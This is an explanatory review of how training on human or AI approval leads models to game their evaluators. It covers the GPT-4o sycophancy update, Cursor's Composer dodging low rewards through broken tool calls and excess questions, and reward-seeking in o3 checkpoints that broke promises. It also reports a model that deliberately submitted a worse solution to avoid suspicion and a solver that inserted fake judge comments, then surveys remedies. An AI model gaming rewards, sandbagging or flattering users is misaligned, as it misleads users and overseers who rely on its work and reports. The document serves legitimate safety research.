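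In the control, the reward required a program to pass every test, and correctness improved, so the policy was able to learn to write better programs. When only the two easiest tests counted, correctness hardly rose, but the students approved more of the programs.

The limit on output length is still a flaw that could have contributed to the result. The policy could write at most 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to follow. In the forum version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect in programming, but they did not retrain the programming policy to find out.

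The programming experiment therefore supports the original claim better, but only in a fairly specific form. A policy rewarded for passing a few simple checks can learn to pass the checks that people make without getting better at the task. The researchers chose those checks after watching people work, and the correlation with later verdicts shows that they chose well. But a reward model trained on real ratings might also have learned signs of quality that two tests miss, and ten students are a small sample for estimating how often people would be misled.

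### Later training studies

Recent studies have asked people to judge trained policies, but these judgments do not measure the gap between approval and correctness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that a majority of annotators preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original policy's answer in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The annotators were not experts, and the paper calls the test a small preference check. A policy that had only become more persuasive could produce the same figures.

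*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) used evaluators with more expertise. It trained Qwen3-32B to write abstracts of grant proposals that a larger model could not tell from real ones. People who held or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field then tried to pick out the generated abstract. Training made both these people and a set of AI judges mistake the real abstract for the generated one much more often, and the people seem to have been easier to fool. This is further evidence that what a policy learns from an AI judge can carry over to human experts. But the model was trained to imitate real abstracts, and an abstract that passes for real may describe a good or bad project.

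A third study measures correctness but has no human evaluators. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The trained model saw each problem in full, and the judge saw the problem and the written solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. A model can therefore learn to exploit its evaluator even when the model has all the information it needs to do the work. This judge was limited by its ability, whereas the judge in the reading task lacked the text.

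Single training runs are also uncertain evidence in this dispute. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times by the same procedure on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny rounding differences were enough to change the outcome. If the honesty of arguments varies as much, a policy that invents quotations in one run might not do so in the next. The two-point fall in accuracy in the original run could easily be luck. The 23-point gain in the repaired run is larger than the 15-point range of solve rates in those 20 runs. But in their eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model, solve rates ranged from 30% to 62%, so a second repaired run might gain much less or much more.

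## Reports from products and laboratory training runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained mostly small models and either simulated the evaluators or recruited them for the study. Companies train much larger models on the reactions of their own users, and a few have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts cover more realistic conditions than the experiments but provide less evidence about causes.

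### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

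The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to release the update.

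By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model. In a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison said he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers.

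The A/B results deserved less weight than they got. They consisted of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test will favour a more agreeable model.

OpenAI is sure about what it changed, what its tests measured and why it released the update, but less sure why the model became sycophantic. In its "early assessment", each of the changes may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct way to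 measure that reward's effect.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points less than an honest one on the main reward, but 0.5 points more on user feedback. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the developer adds user feedback with a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer's total is still 0.05 points lower. If the developer instead halves the weight of the main reward without adding user feedback, it is 0.15 points lower. With both changes, it is 0.1 points higher, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

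The users who rated the flattering answers could read them in full but couldn't see what would happen if they followed the advice. For example, someone whom ChatGPT encourages to send an angry message will usually rate the encouragement before the reply arrives. The experiments on imagined disputes also found that people rate supportive answers higher even when the support is unwarranted, so OpenAI's suspicion about user feedback is plausible.

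### Training a coding model on what its users do

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on how users respond to the model's work instead of asking them for ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interaction with it, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version shows no serious decline on a set of tests, Cursor releases it and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback concerns the version in training or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on older versions to make over-optimisation more likely.

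In an A/B test, the method made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often, and it reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. Because the test compared groups of users over the same period, it is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the first two figures measure how users reacted, and an edit with an undiscovered bug stays in the code just as a correct one does. Jackson and colleagues also give no margins of error and no separate measure of whether the code was correct.

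Cursor reports two ways in which its model Composer learned to avoid low rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which Composer uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples in training as negative examples.

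A simpler mechanism than the deliberate behaviour Jackson and colleagues describe could explain the broken calls. Training never used examples with broken calls, so it could not reward them directly. But it did make ordinary failed attempts less likely, and the probability they lost had to go to other outputs. On a task where Composer almost never succeeded, few of those other outputs were successes, so broken calls could become more common because training did not make them less likely.

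The second exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written, and it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions, since asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward formula, asking never lowered the reward enough to discourage it, and Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the formula.

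Both exploits took advantage of how Cursor calculated the reward. Neither depended on deceiving the user, who could see that a tool call had failed or that Composer had asked yet another question. They were therefore failures of the proxy, like the endless Pong rallies of 2017, and Cursor could fix them by correcting it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes exploits harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people with work to finish complain, and each complaint helps the company find the flaw. The argument is a good one when users notice the failure. Training on real users also avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. But Composer gets its feedback within about an hour, and a security hole or a design that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for months. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents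 to work for hours between messages from the user. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But the user will also have more work to check at once, and may check less of it.

### Tuning for votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, and companies advertise their rankings. Votes can shape a model even if the company never trains on them, because the company can choose to publish the version that voters prefer.

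When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. A note in the announcement acknowledged that the score came from an experimental version optimised for conversation. Developers could not download this version, which tended to write long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests. When they added the version that Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

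That drop suggests that tuning a model for voters can raise its rank by many places. We can't tell from it whether the experimental version gave worse answers, since the ranking measures only what voters preferred. Either way, people who chose Llama 4 because of its rank were misled, because they got a different model from the one voters had rated so highly.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's rules favoured a few large companies, some of which could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the period before Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero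 to 70% more than doubled its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena. The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that a company that chooses to submit fewer versions is not being treated unfairly.

Private testing can raise a model's score through luck or by selecting for what voters prefer. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a typical random error of ten points, the top-scoring version will appear about 20 points better than it is. Collecting new votes on that version removes this advantage. But if voters prefer one version, perhaps because it is more flattering, its lead will persist in new votes. The company has then applied best-of-N sampling to whole models, with approval as the score. More accurate vote counting would only make that selection more effective.

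If every developer could test 27 versions, the ranking would be fairer, but the top models would not necessarily be better, because they would all be selected more strongly for whatever voters like.

### Whether training teaches a model to side with its grader

Flattery, broken tool calls and chatty answers are tricks that each suit a particular way of scoring. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. It could then exploit a new grader without first discovering a new trick by trial and error. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their "grader" is usually an automated process that scores the model's outputs in place of a human evaluator.

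Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research therefore created a conflict between the grader's rewards and the developers' wishes.

1. They wrote documents in the style of news articles, papers and textbooks about an invented disagreement over coding style. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences.
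2. They trained two copies of the same model, one on each set of documents.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate in the copy whose documents describe a grader that likes list comprehensions, minus the rate in the other copy. If the rates are 70% and 30%, for example, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows neither the grader's preference nor the users' has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap.

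Training two copies of the model on opposing sets of documents rules out some simpler explanations. If a single model used more list comprehensions after reading about graders who like them, the documents might just have brought them to mind, or the model might have inferred that users like them too. With two copies, both read about both styles, and the documents differ only in which style graders prefer and which users prefer. The researchers put these claims in training documents rather than in the prompt because models can recognise a stated conflict as a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that.

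Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation against one another, the gaps changed little. Training had therefore increased the influence of graders in particular, rather than simply making the model more likely to follow any authority.

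Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. One copy had learned from its documents that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke its promise.

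| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Documents about graders who reward finishing the task barely changed that rate, but documents about graders who reward honesty almost eliminated the behaviour, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the honest copy might have concluded that the model kept its promises.

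The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measured gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, but Redwood had judged that it learned the cheating less thoroughly.

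The o3 models sometimes wrote openly about their graders. In one handpicked example, the user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. On tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that a grader would reward in 39–42%. The models must have taken some of those actions without mentioning a grader, so someone reading their reasoning would have missed them.

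This is the best-controlled evidence on this subject from a major laboratory's training run, but it concerns checkpoints that had no safety training and that customers never used. The run also relied on rewards other than users' approval, so it doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings produce the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking may vary with the situation. In ordinary conversation, a model might follow habits about what pleases users, and it might think about graders only on tasks that resemble its training.

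In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a small project for an AI safety course, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on the open model Olmo 3. The project compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the project was small and Olmo 3 may have had much less of this training than o3. But the evidence for growth during training still comes from a single run of one company's model.

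### Why more varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework could help explain why reward-seeking might grow in some training runs and not in others. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, training on a greater variety of tasks favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

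Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them are on one kind of task, the model can learn a good routine for that task and has little need to predict what the grader will check. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the model gets only ten attempts to learn each routine. But it can practise predicting what the grader will check on all 1,000, provided that what it learns on one task carries over to the others.

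An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, works this out in a simple model. Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own level of skill, which improves with use. On a single task, reward-seeking can win by scoring better from the start, provided the task-specific approach doesn't catch up too quickly, or by learning fast enough to overtake it. Adding tasks helps reward-seeking if its skill carries over between them at least as well as task-specific skills do. In simulations, a large enough variety of tasks made reward-seeking dominant even when it was rare at first, and the rarer it was, the more variety this took.

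*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously. For example, its model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help attempts that reason about the grader. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader might be useful only to an AI that already knows how to do the task, in which case training would have more to gain by improving that knowledge. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks, so a strategy can be general without being reward-seeking. Given these objections, the prediction remains a hypothesis to test. Variety may strengthen all general skills, and whether it strengthens reward-seeking more than the others depends on quantities that researchers would have to measure in real runs.

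The prediction matters for developers because they also commonly use varied training to correct narrow tricks. A model that has learned to please one kind of evaluator does badly with a different kind, so adding evaluators should expose it. But a reward-seeking model would adapt to each evaluator and score well with all of them.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano was lead author on the 2017 paper that set out the modern version of RLHF. In November, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He is concerned that this kind of training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

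Other researchers expect AI to develop more slowly. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would accelerate its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work. If that is right, there may be many more years to correct bad training signals. But these are forecasts of AI capability, not evidence about whether models are learning to game their graders.

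The published cases support the second half of Christiano's argument much better than they support the forecast. Composer learned to avoid bad scores, and the late o3 checkpoint broke or kept its promises depending on what its grader rewarded. A takeover requires further steps, such as models pursuing reward over long periods, acting against people to get it and escaping correction. None of these reports tested those steps.

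### How failures become public

A company can report a failure only if somebody there has noticed it. The GPT-4o update produced flattery that people recognised within days, and Composer's questions showed up in a graph of how often it edited code. A chatbot that falsely confirms a booking and gets a thumbs-up leaves neither kind of trace, because its ratings look like those of a chatbot that makes the booking. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy exploits, and the shortage of reports about convincing ones is not evidence that they are rare.

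Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model called Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case came to light only because the model wrote down this reasoning.

Companies also decide what to publish about the failures they find. OpenAI published its detailed account after the update had drawn public attention and Willison had criticised its first explanation as thin. Cursor described its two exploits after it had dealt with both, in an article about how well its method works. Published reports can also make failures look more common than they are, since a company has little reason to write about uneventful training on user feedback. The number of published cases therefore gives no estimate of how often such training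 goes wrong.

Most of these accounts also lack the comparison needed to identify a cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Cursor compared a new version of Composer with an older one, not with a version trained on a different signal. Outsiders can't run these comparisons because they have neither the models nor the feedback data.

Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI limits their access but has agreed to let them publicly explain those limits. They will look for models that try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control, and for training that encourages this. That is a narrower subject than over-optimising for approval, and it might not cover a model that simply tells its users what they want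 to hear.

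## Trials of remedies

Cursor could repair Composer's reward formula because its staff had noticed what the model was doing. When bad work looks like good work, developers need remedies that don't depend on spotting each failure. They can optimise less strongly for the score, correct the score, help the evaluator see more of the work, or try to get the missing information from the model itself.

### Limiting the pressure

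*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the reward model scores the finished answer once, while a KL penalty applies to each token for departing from the starting policy. If the starting policy gave a token a 25% chance and the trained policy gives it 50%, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, multiplied by a coefficient that the developer chooses.

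Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score regardless of the penalty used in training, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Stopping early prevents damage only if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. Without expert judgements the developer has to guess, but a few hundred may be enough to find the peak, even if they are far too few to train on.

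Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models score an answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, the policy receives 0.9, so the third model's mistake does not raise its reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a group of small reward models combined with a small KL penalty kept the policy close to its best performance for 10,000 training steps, even though 25% of the training labels were noisy. The paper concludes that such groups remove the need for early stopping.

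That conclusion is too broad for human approval, because every model in the group learns any bias that most evaluators share. If all five models share a bias and score an answer 1.2, the lowest score is still 1.2. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) notes an earlier finding that groups work better when each member is pretrained separately, which is expensive and still leaves them with the same human labels. Taking the lowest score also means that one unfairly harsh model can give a good answer a low final score.

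### Correcting a known bias

If developers know what evaluators wrongly reward, they can subtract it from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive such a correction for sycophancy. On prompts where the user is mistaken, the corrected score is

r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β, or zero if that is negative.

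Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

In the earlier example, agreeing answers always scored 1, while corrections scored 0 in 95% of cases and 2 in the other 5%. The penalty should be about 0.72 at β = 1 and 0.35 at β = 2. At β = 3 it should be zero, because the rare high-scoring corrections already keep agreement down. A developer who changes the strength of training therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

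The correction holds agreement at the starting policy's level, so it does not remove existing sycophancy. Its advantage is that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, it selects the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary RLHF would have produced. Shapira and colleagues develop this remedy only in theory, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

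To apply the penalty, the developer needs to know both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would also punish the policy for agreeing with users who are right. Agreement can also be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that favour the user's view. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn the kinds of agreement that the detector misses. The penalty also covers only the bias that the developer thought to measure, so it would not discourage a false booking confirmation.

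*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the biased reward but tells the model how biased it is. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, and after training the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that the model has never encountered. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility as described in the prompt.

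When the prompt then described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the description and three remained sycophantic. The task also favoured the method, because some of the evaluators in training already rewarded corrections more than endorsements, and every description was accurate. A developer could not write an accurate description if all its evaluators shared an unrecognised blind spot.

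A second test used politically slanted training data. The descriptions reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. They raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, while the original model had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

### Critics and debates

Other remedies give evaluators information they would otherwise lack. Hindsight feedback shows them a simulated outcome, and a critic points out possible errors in the work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code.

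The critic itself learned from human ratings, so it could have learned to write criticism that merely sounds good. To reduce this risk, the researchers paid contractors to hide bugs in code and describe what they had done. The contractors then rated critiques of that code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

Contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer false bugs than the critic did alone.

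In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer, as a policy does in ordinary RLHF. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the judges could not read. Debate helped both people and weaker models judge correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, and later work found smaller benefits when judges could already see the material. Part of the gain therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

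Trials with people since then have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. After a debate they were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges instructed to imitate such people were right 78.5% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of other ways to help people oversee a model, none of which did better overall than letting them consult it. The model was highly accurate in those studies, which left little for the extra help to improve.

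*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of debate on unfamiliar scientific topics, with 507 people in total across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of a question, and participants chose an answer before and after reading the arguments.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
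|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, debate, tested on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Several judges, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the third row doesn't establish this because its p-value is 1.0.

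The advantage over consultancy is less certain than the abstract suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, and the percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups that small. Even if debate caused the whole improvement, a judge who picks the right one of two options 58% of the time provides a weak training signal.

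Debate also relies on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for a true claim gave AI models less of an advantage than it gave people, and suggests that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. An opposing debater might restore the advantage by exposing false claims, but can also attack true ones.

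*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps AI judges by comparing debate with consultancy for five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, debate made the judge more accurate, mainly because it cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. In one pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% in debates. A developer can measure the critic's accuracy relative to the judge's, and how much the judge checks, before relying on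 a critic, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single independent critique may be enough.

### Training with a critic

In the mathematics experiment where a policy learned to exploit a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues also trained a version with a critic. One model solved problems in some attempts and criticised solutions in others. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

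| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining as it had with the judge alone, so a developer without an answer key would not need to guess when to stop optimising.

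The solver trained on the judge alone learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. When a real critic was present, this trick did not appear late in training.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, including when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Giving the solver a chance to reply in an added round partly made up for the weaker judge.

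Both the judge and the critic could read the full problem and solution. If a software assistant deletes an error message before anyone sees it, a critic that reads the same log as the evaluator cannot see the error either. To critique hidden work, the critic needs information the evaluator lacks, such as the original log or the product data.

### Training for work that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on primary-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose, but people with limited time found the solutions harder to judge.

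They therefore trained a large model together with a smaller one, called the verifier, in repeated rounds.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the large model earns reward for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect but convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

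Without the sneaky role, the verifier would have little practice with convincing mistakes. Over the rounds of training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, although the verifier in training was a small model, not a person. A solution that convinces a small model can therefore also convince people, whether it is right or wrong. This makes the method useful, but the training also makes the model better at deceiving people.

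The helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this loss by using one model to find the solution and another to translate it into a form that the verifier can check.

Kirchner and colleagues trained both models using the known right answer to every problem. The method could help where developers can check results but want readers to follow the reasoning. It offers less for open-ended advice, where nobody has the answers and approval matters most.

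### Inspecting some of the work in full

An evaluator who can't examine everything can examine a random sample thoroughly. In the three-outcome example, correct work scored 1 and disguised failures scored 1.2. Suppose an audit always exposes a disguised failure, reducing its score to 0, and leaves the score of correct work unchanged. If the evaluator audits a fraction a of outputs and the policy can't tell which, a disguised failure scores 1.2 × (1 − a) on average. Correct work therefore scores higher on average when a is more than one sixth.

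The table shows the effect on the policy at β = 20, where training without audits left only 18% of the work correct.

| Share audited | Average score of a disguised failure | Correct work | Disguised failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 18% | 82% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 71% | 29% |
| One sixth | 1.0 | 92% | 8% |
| 25% | 0.9 | 99% | 1% |

Auditing less than a sixth of outputs still delays the decline. The required share depends on how attractive the failures are. If failures scored 2, the evaluator would have to audit more than half of all outputs. A harsher penalty reduces the number of audits needed. If an exposed failure scored −2.8, auditing slightly more than 5% would be enough.

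Random audits are much less effective in best-of-N sampling, because the system can pick a disguised failure that wasn't audited. With 25% of candidates audited, best-of-50 would still return a disguised failure 85% of the time, compared with 92% without audits. The evaluator would have to audit the answer the system selects.

The assumption that audits always succeed is a strong one. If audits expose only a random half of disguised failures, the required share doubles to one third. The problem is worse if audits always miss the same kind of failure. Suppose that one in ten disguised failures can pass any audit, and the evaluator audits 25% of outputs. At β = 20, these failures alone would grow from 0.5% to about 31% of the policy's work. An audit that initially catches 90% of disguised failures can therefore become much less effective as training favours the remaining 10%.

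The audits in Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task avoided this problem because a program could determine the right answer. An audit of a software installation may be nearly as reliable if the auditor can examine the machine, but an audit of career advice cannot be until the career has unfolded.

The same calculation shows why false alarms matter when critics replace audits. If a critic wrongly rejects 20% of correct work, the average score of correct work falls to 0.8. The critic must then expose more than a third of disguised failures, instead of a sixth, to remove the advantage of disguising them.

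### Working out what the evaluator believed

Belief-aware RLHF changes how training interprets the feedback rather than what the evaluator sees. If evaluators approve of a robot hand hovering near an object because they think it is grasping the object, training could reward grasping rather than hovering.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré use a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the object, because listing every run that an evaluator might imagine is impractical. Each feature has a value, and the evaluator's rating is the sum of those values, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present.

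Suppose an evaluator thinks that one clip shows a grasp with 90% probability and hovering with 10%, and rates it 0.9. The evaluator is evenly divided about a second clip and rates it 0.5. If g is the value of grasping and h the value of hovering, then

0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9

0.5g + 0.5h = 0.5

The only solution is g = 1 and h = 0. The algorithm has learned that hovering is worthless, even though the evaluator was never sure of seeing it. With only the first clip, it could not have ruled out g = 0.9 and h = 0.9, which would reward both behaviours equally. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback is no longer ambiguous if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

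Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list can work if it can express every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true list allows, and if the beliefs modelled with it also leave no ambiguity. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical, so we don't know how well this would work with real evaluators.

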